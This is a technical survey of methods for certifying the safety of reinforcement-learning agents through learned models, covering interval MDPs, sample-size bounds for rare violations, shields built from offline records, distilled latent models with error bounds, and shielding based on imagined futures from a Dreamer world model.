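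In one example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. After five tries, one of which reached the target, the upper bound on the probability of reaching it is 0.68. After 500 tries, the bounds are roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An earlier method would have needed more than a billion steps on the same example before its first update.

If the algorithm knows how many next states each action has, it can wait until it has seen them all. The remaining probability can then lead only to those states, so the algorithm assigns it to the riskiest of them instead of to the target. Ashok and colleagues ran both versions for half an hour on 16 benchmark problems. With this knowledge, the gap between the upper and lower bound fell below 0.01 on 15 problems. Without it, the gap fell below 0.1 on only six, and on five the algorithm learned nothing. On the "wlan" benchmark, both versions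 explored all 2,954 states, but only the version with this knowledge found the exact answer, while the other was left with a gap of 0.87.

A weaker kind of knowledge is a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 0.1%, about 3,000 visits without seeing a particular transition are enough to rule it out at 95% confidence. But such a minimum is hard to justify for rare faults.

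### How one-step errors add up

Engineers often know only that a model's one-step predictions are accurate to within some error. They can use a short argument to derive from this a bound on the error in the estimated risk.

Suppose that from every state, the learned distribution over next states is within total variation distance α of the true one. If the real and learned processes start in the same state, their distributions over next states share at least 1 − α of their probability. We can therefore draw the two next states jointly so that they are equal with probability at least 1 − α, while each still follows its own distribution. This construction is called a coupling.

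Repeating the joint draw keeps the two histories identical for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − α)ⁿ. Identical histories either both cross the limit or both stay within it. The two risks can therefore differ by no more than the probability that the histories separate:

|true risk − learned risk| ≤ 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ nα

Suppose the chance of crossing the limit from the warm state is 1% in the learned cooling model but 2% in the real system, where the chance of staying warm is one percentage point lower. The total variation distance is then 0.01 from the warm state and 0 from the normal state, so α = 0.01. Over 24 hours, the error bound is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 percentage points. The 24-hour risk is 1.5% in the model and 2.9% in the real system, a difference of 1.4 points, which is about a fifteenth of the bound.

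No tighter bound exists that uses only α and n. If a model leaves out a hazard that occurs with probability α at every step, the two risks differ by exactly 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. The bound is loose for the cooling controller because the model is wrong only about warm hours, and the room is rarely warm.

Taking this into account gives a much tighter bound. The two histories can separate only in a warm hour, and then with a probability of 0.01. In the learned model, the room is warm for an average of 1.48 of the 24 hours, so the risks differ by at most 1.48 × 0.01, or about 1.5 percentage points. In general, engineers can replace nα with the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to each state times the error in that state. A large error therefore adds little to the bound if the agent rarely enters that state. Engineers can compute the expected visits from the learned model alone.

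Using nα itself requires very precise predictions. To keep the error in a 24-hour risk below half a percentage point, α must be about 0.0002. Hoeffding's inequality then requires over 40 million visits to a state, even if that state has only two possible successors. Doubling the horizon halves the required α and so quadruples the number of visits. The theorems in a later section on sampling futures from a learned model must also account for this accumulation of errors.

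### How much data a rare event needs

How long would operators have to log the cooled room to estimate the 1% crossing probability to within half a percentage point, at 95% confidence? The textbook answer uses the normal approximation, which treats the error in the count as bell-shaped:

N = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,521 visits to the warm state

The room is warm only about 6.6% of the time, if it returns to normal after each crossing. So 1,521 warm hours take about 23,000 hours of operation. Other methods need more:

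| Method | Visits to "warm" | Hours of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1,521 | 23,000 (2.6 years) |
| Clopper–Pearson | about 2,300 | 35,000 (4 years) |
| Hoeffding | 73,778 | 1.1 million (128 years) |

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many observations because its bound is the same for every probability, including 50%, where counts fluctuate most. The variance of a single observation is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.0099 at 1%, which accounts for a factor of 25. The inequality is also conservative by a factor of about two even at 50%.

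The normal approximation has the opposite fault, since its ranges can miss the true probability more often than the stated confidence permits. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, advise against it for this reason and recommend the Clopper–Pearson range or a corrected version of the Wilson range. The upper limit of a Clopper–Pearson range is the probability at which a count no higher than the observed one would have a 2.5% chance. The range achieves at least the stated confidence for every true probability. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that replacing Hoeffding's inequality reduces the number of samples needed by only 17% to 31%, but they assumed the hardest case, a probability of 50%. The reduction is far larger for rare violations, as the table shows.

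Even 2.6 years of data would not be enough to show that the cooling system's risk over 24 hours is below 2%. If the crossing probability is between 0.5% and 1.5%, and the chance of staying warm changes to offset it, the 24-hour risk is between 0.75% and 2.2%. To bring the top of that range below 2%, the upper limit on the crossing probability has to fall to about 1.36%. By the normal approximation, this takes about 2,900 warm hours, or five years of data.

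Calibrating the model also requires the room to overheat about 15 times in the first 2.6 years. A building manager might tolerate that, but 15 collisions would be unacceptable for calibrating a model of a car.

Operators can shorten the wait if they can choose the starting state. They could collect 1,521 observations in 63 days by repeatedly heating the room to the warm state and watching it for an hour. Meggendorfer and colleagues distinguish this kind of access from simulations that always restart at the beginning and from fixed records of the past. Most logs of real systems are fixed records, which are the least convenient for studying rare states.

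Fitting a model adds no information to the log. The same 23,000 hours contain 963 days. If each began with a normal room, counting the days with a crossing would give the daily risk to within about 0.8 percentage points, almost as precise as the model's 0.7 points. The model is more useful for finding the risk over other horizons or from other starting states, which it can do without new data. It also helps when a violation takes several unusual steps in a row and engineers can study each step separately.

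### Probably approximately correct models

A result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if it lies within a chosen distance ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. A learned model with valid ranges gives a PAC result for the risk. If the data are fixed, however, ε cannot be chosen, and in the worst case the range for the risk is 0 to 1.

A fixed horizon makes PAC guarantees much easier to obtain. Suppose a boiler has a 0.01% chance of bursting and a 0.01% chance of being retired every hour. The chance that it ever bursts is 50%. If a learned model puts the hourly chance of bursting at 0.0001%, its error is less than 0.01 percentage points per step, but the resulting chance that the boiler ever bursts is only 1%. Over 24 hours, the nα bound limits the error in the chance of a burst to about a quarter of a percentage point.

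Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on sequences of events. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that an algorithm can learn to satisfy an LTL requirement, with a PAC guarantee and a reasonable number of samples in every environment, only if a finite number of steps decides whether a run meets the requirement. This condition allows "never overheat in the next 24 hours" but rules out "never overheat". Methods for unlimited horizons therefore need extra information. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), some use the list of possible transitions and others use the minimum transition probability.

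Estimating only the probabilities that affect the answer also helps. Meggendorfer and colleagues first look for parts of the model whose exact probabilities do not affect the requirement. If a state has two successors, they estimate one probability and subtract it from 1 to get the other. If a state can be entered only through one transition, they can estimate the probability of the whole path through the state, instead of multiplying two uncertain estimates.

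Tests on nine problems measured how much of a dataset these methods needed to match the precision of the standard method using the full dataset. On six of the nine, they needed less than a tenth. In a Pac-Man model, 99 samples gave the same precision as 1,560 with the standard method, and in one network protocol, 455 gave the same precision as 61,140. On two problems the reduction was only about twofold, so the savings depend heavily on the structure of the model.

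Suilen and colleagues designed their ranges to become useful sooner. Each range starts with a weight equivalent to five to ten observations, and real observations gradually outweigh it. If new data contradict the current range, the method gives the old range less weight, and the range can widen again. They compared these ranges with Hoeffding ranges, point estimates and an older learning algorithm, UCRL2. The tests included aircraft collision avoidance, a slippery grid and a betting game, with 100 runs of each. In every environment, the new method was the first to find an optimal policy.

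However, its ranges cannot support a safety guarantee. As long as the data agree with the starting range, the width shrinks as 1/N, but the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N, so with enough data the ranges become narrower than the error they should cover. For the 1% crossing probability and 15,210 warm hours, the upper limit would fall below the true value about one time in five. Meggendorfer and colleagues also note that this method rules out PAC guarantees.

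The same experiments show that point estimates are risky for agents that train inside a learned model, because the resulting policies often did worse in the real environment than in the model. Errors in the model are as likely to exaggerate as to understate the risk of a policy chosen in advance, but an agent that searches for the best policy in the model tends to find one that benefits from those errors. Using worst-case ranges mostly prevented this.

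All these methods assume that the environment's probabilities stay the same while the data accumulate. Suilen and colleagues left the Hoeffding ranges out of their experiments with changing environments because the guarantee does not apply there.

### Shields learned from records

Interval MDPs make it possible to build a shield without knowing the true model. Galesloot and colleagues do this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from fixed records and can't try actions in the environment. Their agent has to reach a target without entering an unsafe state. The shield works like that of Rieder and colleagues, except that it compares each action's worst-case risk with the threshold. In their experiments, there is at least a 90% probability that every action the shield allows also has a risk within the threshold in the real environment. As with the earlier shield, many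 small permitted risks can still add up to more than the threshold over a whole run.

The tests covered four environments, with 1,000 repetitions in each. In the largest, a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded agents with little data learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal. Unshielded agents with the same data also failed to reach the goal, and they risked falling in.

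The theorem probably explains only part of these encouraging results. It requires every state to have at least one action that meets the threshold, which was 1% in the maze. By Hoeffding's inequality, narrowing the margins in a model of that size to one percentage point would take at least 80,000 visits to each state-action pair. Where no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the actions that come closest to it, and the guarantee no longer applies. With small datasets, this must have happened often near the ghosts. The fallback rule evidently works well in these games, but it isn't guaranteed to work elsewhere.

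The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keeps repeated small risks within the limit, but it needs the true model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends that approach to models learned from sampled transitions. Under mild assumptions, its shield admits exactly the policies that are safe for all probabilities within the ranges. As the ranges narrow, the agent can therefore approach the best reward available to a safe policy.

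### Gaussian processes and continuous states

A room's temperature almost never takes exactly the same value twice, so counting visits to individual temperatures doesn't work. Engineers could sort temperatures into bands and count moves between bands, but this wastes information, because if they know how the room behaves at 24.1 and 24.3 degrees, they also know a good deal about how it behaves at 24.2.

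A Gaussian process is a statistical model that assumes the next temperature depends smoothly on the present one. It uses the logged examples to predict the next temperature for every present temperature, with a margin of error that is small near the data and grows with distance from them.

To get an interval MDP, engineers divide the possible temperatures into bands and treat each band as a state. For every pair of bands, they compute the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first to the second. Suppose that one band covers 24.0 to 24.5 degrees and the limit is 25.5. The Gaussian process predicts an average temperature one hour later of 24.2 degrees from the bottom of the band and 24.6 from the top, with a margin of error of 0.1, so the average could be anywhere from 24.1 to 24.7. If random fluctuations around it have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the chance of exceeding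 the limit lies between 0.3% and 5.5%. This is the range for the transition from this band to temperatures above the limit, and the worst-case recursion uses such ranges to bound the probability of a violation.

The range is wide partly because the band is wide and partly because the prediction is uncertain. Using narrower bands shrinks the range without new data. In the lower half of the band, for example, the highest chance of exceeding the limit is only 2.3%. Reducing the prediction's margin of 0.1 degrees requires more data.

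The smoothness assumption allows the model to give useful estimates for temperatures that never occurred in the log, where counting would leave a range of 0 to 1, but it is also the method's weak point. If a valve sticks above 25 degrees and the log contains no temperatures that high, the Gaussian process will extend the pattern from lower temperatures, and its margin of error may be much too small. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of sensors, since ten bands for each of three sensors already make 1,000 states.

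Counting can also work in continuous spaces if engineers have samples of the random disturbance. They can add each sample to the predicted temperature and count how often the sum lands in each band. Badings and colleagues developed probability ranges for continuous systems whose disturbances need not be bell-shaped. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that these ranges are a weaker version of Clopper–Pearson, so Clopper–Pearson could give tighter ranges from the same samples.

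### Training on the violations that a model predicts

A learned model can also show how an agent is likely to fail, and the agent can then practise on those failures. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, use a model this way to reduce violations during training.

The agent explores the real environment while a statistical test tracks how often it enters an unsafe state. If violations are too frequent, exploration stops and the program builds a small MDP from the experience so far. It draws boxes around every unsafe state the agent has entered, merges neighbouring regions that behave alike, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting observed transitions. This reduced a grid world from 3,200 states to 30, and a continuous map of Martian terrain to 149 states.

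The program then searches for a counterexample, the smallest part of the model in which the probability of a violation exceeds the permitted level. It usually finds several, between 6 and 21 on average, by excluding the actions in earlier ones. Each counterexample becomes a small training environment in which the agent replays recorded moves that fit it. The agent receives a penalty for reaching an unsafe state, which lowers the value it assigns to the actions that led there. It then returns to the real environment.

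Ji and Filieri compared the method with standard training in four environments:

| Environment | Safety rate, standard training | Safety rate with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | 30% | 57% |
| Frozen lake | 34% | 44% |
| Continuous grid | 55% | 69% |
| Mars rover | 68% | 78% |

The reported average improvement of 40.3% is the relative increase in the safety rate, and much of it comes from the discrete grid, where the rate almost doubled. The number of violations fell by about 29% on average. Rewards were similar or slightly higher in three environments and lower for the Mars rover, at 0.86 instead of 0.95.

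The method makes training safer, but it doesn't certify that the trained agent is safe. Its model treats every region as safe until the agent has met an unsafe state there, instead of allowing unseen transitions any probability from 0 to 1. This assumption is reasonable for choosing what to practise, since the agent has no recorded failures to replay from places it hasn't been. In a safety check, it would hide the risks that the data can't rule out.

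Engineers can reuse the counts for each state and action when they check the retrained policy, because the counts describe the environment and not the agent. But the new policy may spend its time in states that the old one rarely visited, where the counts are low and the ranges are wide.

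## Compressing observations into a small model that can be checked exactly

Dividing every sensor's range into bands gives far too many states once there are more than a few sensors, and many of those states differ only in ways that don't affect safety. A neural network can instead learn which situations to group together. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) presents a method that does this for an agent that has already finished training. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaces the training procedure with a better one. Both versions produce a model with at most tens of thousands of states, small enough for the backward calculation.

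This method requires only that the agent can run in the environment while a program records what happens. Unlike the methods of Bacci and Parker, it does not need equations for the environment.

### How the compressed model works

The program uses the recorded observations, actions and rewards to train several networks together:

- The encoder turns each observation into a latent state, which was a string of 9 to 14 bits in the 2023 experiments.
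- The transition model gives the probability of each next latent state, given the present one and the action.
- The distilled policy chooses an action from the latent state alone and learns to behave like the original agent.
- If the actions are continuous, such as the thrust of an engine, an action network turns each of a few latent actions into a real one.

In CartPole, the pole-balancing task that Bacci and Parker also used, an observation consists of four numbers that describe the position and speed of the cart and the pole. The encoder compresses them into 9 bits, which gives 2⁹ = 512 latent states.

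The distilled policy can run both in the real environment and in the latent model. In the real environment, the encoder compresses each observation before the policy chooses an action. The latent model has no observations, because the transition model supplies the next latent state directly. With the policy fixed, the latent model is a finite Markov chain whose failure probability a program can compute exactly.

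The original network can't run inside the latent model, because it needs full observations. Two pole angles may share a latent state even though the original network would push the cart left at one angle and right at the other. The guarantee therefore covers only the distilled policy, and operators who want to rely on the guarantee have to deploy that policy instead of the original network.

On five control tasks, the distilled policies earned about as much reward as the originals and sometimes more. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that distillation can remove some erratic behaviour because the new policy has to treat similar situations alike. But they found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

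A distilled policy can also make a mistake that takes it somewhere the original agent never went, where the networks have no training data. One remedy is to let the distilled policy choose some of the actions while the program collects data. For two of the tasks in the 2021 experiments, the distilled policy chose half of the actions at first, and its share gradually fell to zero.

### Which situations can share a latent state

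Suppose the cooling agent's observations include the temperature and whether the corridor lights are on. If the lights have no effect on the temperature or anything else that matters, two situations that differ only in the lights can share a latent state. A room at 24.9 degrees and rising should have a different latent state from a room at 24.9 degrees and falling, because the first is much more likely to overheat.

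Bisimulation makes this idea precise. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and if, for every action, they have the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. This definition is recursive, so we use the coarsest grouping that satisfies it, which always exists. If the model must also predict rewards, bisimilar states must have equal rewards. Merging bisimilar states preserves every probability that can be stated in terms of the labels.

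Exact bisimulation is too strict for a learned model. If one room has a 5% chance of becoming warm and another has a 5.1% chance, the two are not bisimilar, although merging them would do little harm. Delgrange and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two states, which is the largest difference in their values for any property that a certain formal logic can express. Bisimilar states have distance zero. One of these properties is the chance of a failure, with later failures counting for less, so two states at a distance of 0.01 differ in it by at most one percentage point.

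All this requires that states with different labels never share a latent state. A network trained only to compress observations might well merge 25.4 and 25.6 degrees because they are so close, even if the limit is 25.5. The method prevents this by computing the labels with a fixed rule and copying them into reserved bits of the latent state. In CartPole, the encoder learns only six of the nine bits. The other three are labels that record whether the cart is too far to one side, whether the pole leans by more than 0.15 radians, and whether the episode has ended.

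The rule has to compute the labels from the observation, which is easy for a temperature limit. If the observations were camera images, recognising an unsafe situation might require another trained network, and the guarantee would not cover that network's mistakes.

### Repairing the training procedure

The 2021 version uses a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses its input into a code, and a decoder, which is trained to restore the input from the code. A variational autoencoder adds a penalty, which here grows when the transition model predicts the next code badly.

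The encoder can avoid this penalty by giving every observation the same code, which makes the next code perfectly predictable. This failure, called posterior collapse, makes the distilled policy useless even though the model's predictions can still be correct. A policy that always receives the same code can't respond to differences between observations. To prevent collapse, Delgrange and colleagues first rewarded the encoder for using many codes and phased in the penalty slowly. They also replayed recorded transitions that the networks represented poorly or had rarely encountered. In CartPole, the networks began to learn the environment's behaviour properly only after about 400,000 steps.

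The transition model also predicted each bit of the next latent state independently, which was another weakness. Delgrange and colleagues give a small example in which a system moves from its starting state to a goal state with probability 1/2 and to each of two unsafe states with probability 1/4. Each state has a three-bit code, where the first bit means "goal" and the second means "unsafe". In the next state's code, the three bits are 1 with probability 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. A model that treats the bits as independent gives the goal state a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16. It also gives 3/16 to staying in the starting state and 1/4 to codes that are both "goal" and "unsafe", though neither outcome is possible in the real system. To get around this in the 2021 experiments, the program discarded the learned transition probabilities and estimated new ones by counting transitions over 200,000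 further steps.

The training objective also used a substitute for the model's one-step error rather than the error itself. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that improving this substitute does not necessarily give the theoretical guarantee, although it worked well in practice.

The 2023 version fixes all three problems. Its transition model predicts the bits in order, each depending on the earlier ones, so it can learn that a state is never both "goal" and "unsafe". Its training objective includes the one-step error itself. Another term compares how often the original agent and the distilled policy make each latent transition, which pushes the distilled policy to imitate the original. Collapse did not occur, because the objective compares the overall frequencies of the codes with an even distribution.

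These comparisons use the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability between outcomes needed to turn one distribution into another, where movement is the amount of probability multiplied by how far it moves. If any two different latent states are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance. Computing the Wasserstein distance directly would be impractical, so two extra networks learn to estimate it during training. The 2023 version distilled policies up to ten times faster than the first version, and its latent models were generally more accurate.

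### The bound on the error

The bound is on a discounted failure probability, in which a failure after t steps is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. This equals the probability of a failure before the run stops, if the run stops at random with probability 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.99, runs last about 100 steps on average.

The result can differ a lot from the probability in a bounded requirement. The cooling controller has a 1.5% chance of overheating the room within 24 hours, but its discounted failure probability with γ = 0.99 is 6%, because many of the randomly stopped runs last longer than a day.

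Let L be the model's average one-step error. To define it, take a state that the distilled policy visits in the real environment and the action that it chooses there. The environment then has some true distribution over next latent states, and the transition model predicts another. L is the total variation distance between the two, averaged over all the states and actions that occur as the policy runs. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

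average gap in discounted failure probability ≤ γL / (1 − γ),

where the gap is the difference between the real environment and the latent model.

The proof is short. Call the average gap D. In an unsafe state, both failure probabilities are 1, so there is no gap. In any other state, the gap has two parts. One is the gap that already exists at the next state. Because the policy visits states in stable long-run proportions, this part averages at most D. The other part comes from the model's wrong probabilities for the next latent state. Since a failure probability lies between 0 and 1, this part averages at most L. Discounting multiplies both parts by γ, so

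D ≤ γ(D + L),

and solving for D gives the bound.

With a fixed horizon of n steps and no discounting, the same argument gives a bound of nL. This is like the earlier bound nα, except that α was the error in the worst state and L is an average. An average is much easier to measure, because the operators only have to run the policy and check how well the model predicts each step.

### Averages, starting states and ergodicity

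Averaging also weakens the guarantee. If the model were completely wrong in states that account for one step in 10,000, this would add at most 0.0001 to L. In a safe system, the states just before a violation may be about that rare.

A safety requirement usually concerns one starting state, but the bound applies to the average gap over all the states the policy visits. The gap at a single state can be as large as the average gap divided by the share of time spent in that state. If every episode starts in the same state and lasts 200 steps, the policy spends about 1/200 of its time there, so the bound for the starting state is about 200 times the bound on the average.

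The proof also assumes that the environment is ergodic. Roughly, this means that the system can always return to any state it has visited, and that its long-run share of time in each state doesn't depend on where it began. Simulated tasks satisfy this condition if they restart after every episode, since the restart can be treated as one more transition. Physical systems may not satisfy it, because some changes are permanent. For example, a boiler that bursts can't return to its earlier states, so its long-run average describes only the burst state. Delgrange and colleagues note that without ergodicity, the guarantee covers only the sets of states that the system eventually enters and never leaves.

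### Results on five control tasks

Delgrange and colleagues tested the 2023 version on CartPole and four other standard tasks. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part arm up to a certain height, and in Pendulum, it swings a rod up and holds it upright. In LunarLander, it lands a small spacecraft.

For each task, they picked the distilled policy with the best combination of reward and model accuracy, and computed its discounted failure probability in the latent model with γ = 0.99. In CartPole, failure meant an unsafe position or angle before the end of the episode. In MountainCar, Acrobot and LunarLander, it meant that the episode ended before the agent had reached its goal or landed safely, and in Pendulum that the episode ended with the rod in an unsafe position. They also measured an upper limit on L that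 holds with high probability. The last column of the table multiplies this limit by γ/(1 − γ) = 99:

| Task | Latent states | Computed failure value | Upper limit on L | Bound on average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53 |

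Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 13 or 40 does not restrict the gap between them. The bound restricts the gap only when L is below about 0.01. To guarantee an average gap of at most one percentage point, L would have to be about 0.0001, 1,300 times smaller than the best value in the table.

A smaller discount factor would reduce the bound, but it would also make the result less useful because it would give less weight to later failures. For LunarLander, the bound falls below 1 when γ is less than about 0.88. At that level, a failure 20 steps ahead would count less than a tenth as much as an immediate one.

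Discounting can make the computed failure values much lower than the actual probability of failure. In Acrobot, the agent fails by running out of time, which happens after 500 steps in the usual version of the task. With γ = 0.99, a certain failure at that point would have a value of only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. If the tested version had the same time limit, a computed value of 0.002 could mean that the agent fails in about 30% of episodes.

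The latent models may still be much more accurate than the bound can show. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the total discounted reward in the latent model with the average total in the real environment. If rewards are scaled as the theory requires, this total can range from −50 to 50. The two totals differed by only 0.04 for LunarLander and by between 2.2 and 4.3 for the other tasks.

This is encouraging, but it does not replace a comparison of failure rates, and the table of results has no failure rates measured in the real environment. The largest difference in reward is about 4% of the possible range. An error of four percentage points in the failure probability would be larger than four of the five computed probabilities.

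### Why the measured error stays high

Measuring L exactly would require the true distribution over next latent states, but in a continuous environment the agent sees only one outcome from each state. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on L. They calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the latent state that actually came next, and average this over every step.

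This estimate stays above zero even for a perfect model if the environment is random. Suppose a model correctly gives each side of a coin a probability of 50%. Whichever side comes up, the program records an error of 0.5. The cooling table has the same problem. The average recorded error is 1 − 0.95² − 0.05² = 0.095 from the normal state and about 0.43 from the warm state. Since the room is warm about 6.6% of the time, the overall estimate is 0.12. With γ = 0.99, the bound for a perfect model of this three-state room would therefore be about 12.

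Delgrange and colleagues write that randomness in the latent model can leave a residual in the estimate of L, and that the true value will often be lower. They don't expect either the estimate or the true value to reach zero, because compressing a continuous space into a finite one always loses some precision.

This explanation accounts for less of the high values on the five tasks than it might seem. Apart from the restarts, the usual versions of CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum have deterministic physics. If only one next state is possible, the estimate and the true L have the same average value. The high values for these tasks are therefore mostly real one-step errors caused by the compression.

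For example, suppose one latent state covers pole angles from 1 to 2 degrees, and the pole moves a quarter of a degree per step, so it leaves the state on the fourth step. The latent state doesn't record the exact angle, so the best the model can learn is a 25% chance of leaving at each step. The error is 0.25 on the three steps when the pole stays and 0.75 on the step when it leaves. The average is 0.375, which is close to the value for CartPole.

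In this example, the pole leaves after four steps on average both in reality and in the model, which is accurate enough for some requirements. But if the pole must leave within five steps to avoid a failure, the real pole always does, while the model gives a 24% chance that it doesn't. The estimate of the failure probability can therefore be good or bad when L is large.

Using more latent states doesn't necessarily help. If the latent state in the example covered only half a degree, the pole would leave it after two steps, and L would rise to 0.5. L would fall to zero only if each latent state covered a single step of movement. More states also make the check slower. In LunarLander, Delgrange and colleagues reduced the number of latent states from 65,536 to 16,384 to keep the check practical. That still left about 268 million pairs of present and next latent states for each action.

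About 33,000 steps are enough to measure the estimate to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, according to a formula that Delgrange and colleagues derive from Hoeffding's inequality. But the bound multiplies this margin by 99, which makes it 0.99, almost the full range of a probability. Reducing the final margin to 0.01 would take about 330 million steps by the same formula. As with the cooling log, a method better suited to small probabilities could need far fewer, provided that L is close to zero.

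The formula also treats successive steps as independent. They usually aren't, since a pole that leans left now will probably still lean left at the next step. A run of 33,000 steps may therefore contain much less information than 33,000 independent steps would.

### Later work on learned models with guarantees

*Deep SPI* (2025) uses similar error terms while an agent is still learning. SPI stands for safe policy improvement, a family of methods that replace a policy only if the new one is guaranteed not to perform worse. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, explains that these methods traditionally require an improvement in every model that fits the data. This is close to the worst-case calculation for interval MDPs and has similar limits, since it needs a lot of data and does not scale to general state spaces.

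*Deep SPI* extends the idea to neural networks. It limits how far each update can move the policy and trains the encoder to keep the errors in predicted transitions and rewards small. The limit matters because errors measured under the old policy are a poor guide to the errors in situations that only the new policy would enter. Under these conditions, every update provably improves the policy. On a set of Atari games, the method matched and often outperformed both PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and DeepMDPs, the earlier learned models on which Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez had based their bounds.

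"Safe" here refers only to the expected total reward, which can rise even if the agent crosses a limit more often. *Deep SPI* leaves the use of its models for shields and other formal safety methods to future work. In another experiment, the agent could learn by planning entirely inside the model, but this needed too much data to be practical.

Another approach divides a task into parts, verifies a policy for each part and combines the policies into a strategy for the whole task. Delgrange cites this as evidence that learned models can support verified planning. A model of one corridor, for example, can be much smaller than a model of the whole building, and so easier to learn and check. But the errors in the separate risk estimates still add up.

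The error estimates remain a weak point. Delgrange describes the current ones as conservative and often static, since they assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution or that the agent has explored every state, and proposes updating them continuously. In one example, a delivery robot has trained mainly in the central corridor of a warehouse. It discovers a shortcut that appears to offer a higher reward, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklifts there. The average error L would not reveal the danger, since nearly all the steps used to compute it come from the corridor.

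## Sampling imagined futures from a neural world model

The largest latent model that Delgrange and colleagues checked in 2023 had 16,384 states. Dreamer-type world models are far larger. DreamerV3, the version that Goodall and Belardinelli use, describes each moment with 32 variables, each with 32 possible values, plus a long list of continuous numbers. The 32 variables alone have 32³², or about 10⁴⁸, combinations, so no computer can run the backward calculation over them. A program can still start the model in the current situation, simulate many futures under the policy and count how many contain a violation. Researchers often call these simulated futures "imagined".

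### The parts of a Dreamer model

DreamerV3 learns from recorded images, actions and rewards. A single image often leaves out something that matters. In the racing game Enduro, for example, one image shows where the other cars are but not how fast they are approaching. The model therefore combines a memory with a description of the latest image:

- The recurrent state, h, is the memory. It is a list of continuous numbers, and at every step a network computes the new list from the old one, the last description and the last action.
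- The encoder turns the current image and h into the description, z, which consists of the 32 variables.
- The next-state predictor gives a probability distribution for z from h alone, without the image.
- Further networks, called heads, use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode ends. A decoder reconstructs the image from h and z, which keeps the important content of the image in the latent state.

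While the agent acts in the real environment, the encoder uses the current image to produce z at every step. An imagined future has no images, so the program draws z from the next-state predictor instead. Training brings the predictor's distribution close to the encoder's. Dreamer then trains the policy entirely on imagined futures, each 15 steps long.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a head that predicts violations. Someone has to label every recorded state as safe or unsafe, and the head learns to output 0 for safe states and 10 for unsafe ones. It can output values in between for doubtful cases.

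### Checking an action with 512 futures

Goodall and Belardinelli's method, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), has two predecessors. Bounded prescience shielding, by Giacobbe and colleagues, searches possible futures in the game's own simulator, so it has no model error. In the worst case it has to try every sequence of actions, and the 18 actions of an Atari controller allow about 1.9 million five-step sequences. Goodall and Belardinelli considered it too unwieldy to use during training. Latent shielding, by He and colleagues, replaced the simulator with a learned world model, which made a horizon of 15 steps practical. AMBS uses a longer horizon and has theorems about the accuracy of its estimate.

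The agent has a task policy, which Dreamer trains to earn reward. Whenever the task policy proposes an action, AMBS takes three steps:

1. It simulates m futures in the world model. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the task policy.
2. It counts the futures without a violation.
3. If their share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, a backup policy chooses the action.

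Here Δ is the tolerated risk and ε is a margin for error in the estimate. The published settings are Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.09, m = 512 and a horizon of 30 steps. The required share is therefore 99%, so an action passes if at most 5 of the 512 futures contain a violation. With a perfect model, an action with a 1% risk would pass about 60% of the time, and one with a 2% risk about 6%.

The backup policy is a second network trained inside the world model to keep the predicted cost low. AMBS does not check the backup policy's actions. If the backup policy has not yet learned to avoid violations, replacing the proposed action may not help, and early in training neither policy has learned much.

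The share of safe futures estimates the risk of the task policy running on its own, which engineers need to know if they want to deploy that policy without a shield. The shielded agent switches between two policies, so its risk is different, and AMBS does not estimate it.

### Extending the check with a critic

The model's errors accumulate over longer simulations, so AMBS simulates only 15 of the 30 steps and covers the rest with a critic, a network that estimates the total future cost from a given state. The critic's estimate discounts later costs by a factor of 0.997 per step and excludes everything after the first violation, so it should never exceed 10.

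A violation at step 30 has a discounted cost of 10 × 0.997²⁹, or about 9.17, and an earlier violation has a higher one. The program adds up the predicted costs of the simulated steps and the critic's value for the last simulated state. The program counts the future as safe if the total is below 9.17.

This rule works when the last simulated state determines whether a violation will follow. In a random environment it can fail badly, because the critic's value is an average. Suppose every simulated future ends in a state with a 50% chance of a violation soon afterwards. The critic's value is then about 5, which is below 9.17. The program therefore counts all 512 futures as safe and estimates the risk at zero, when the true risk is about 50%. Dividing the critic's value by 10 and averaging over the futures would give a much better estimate.

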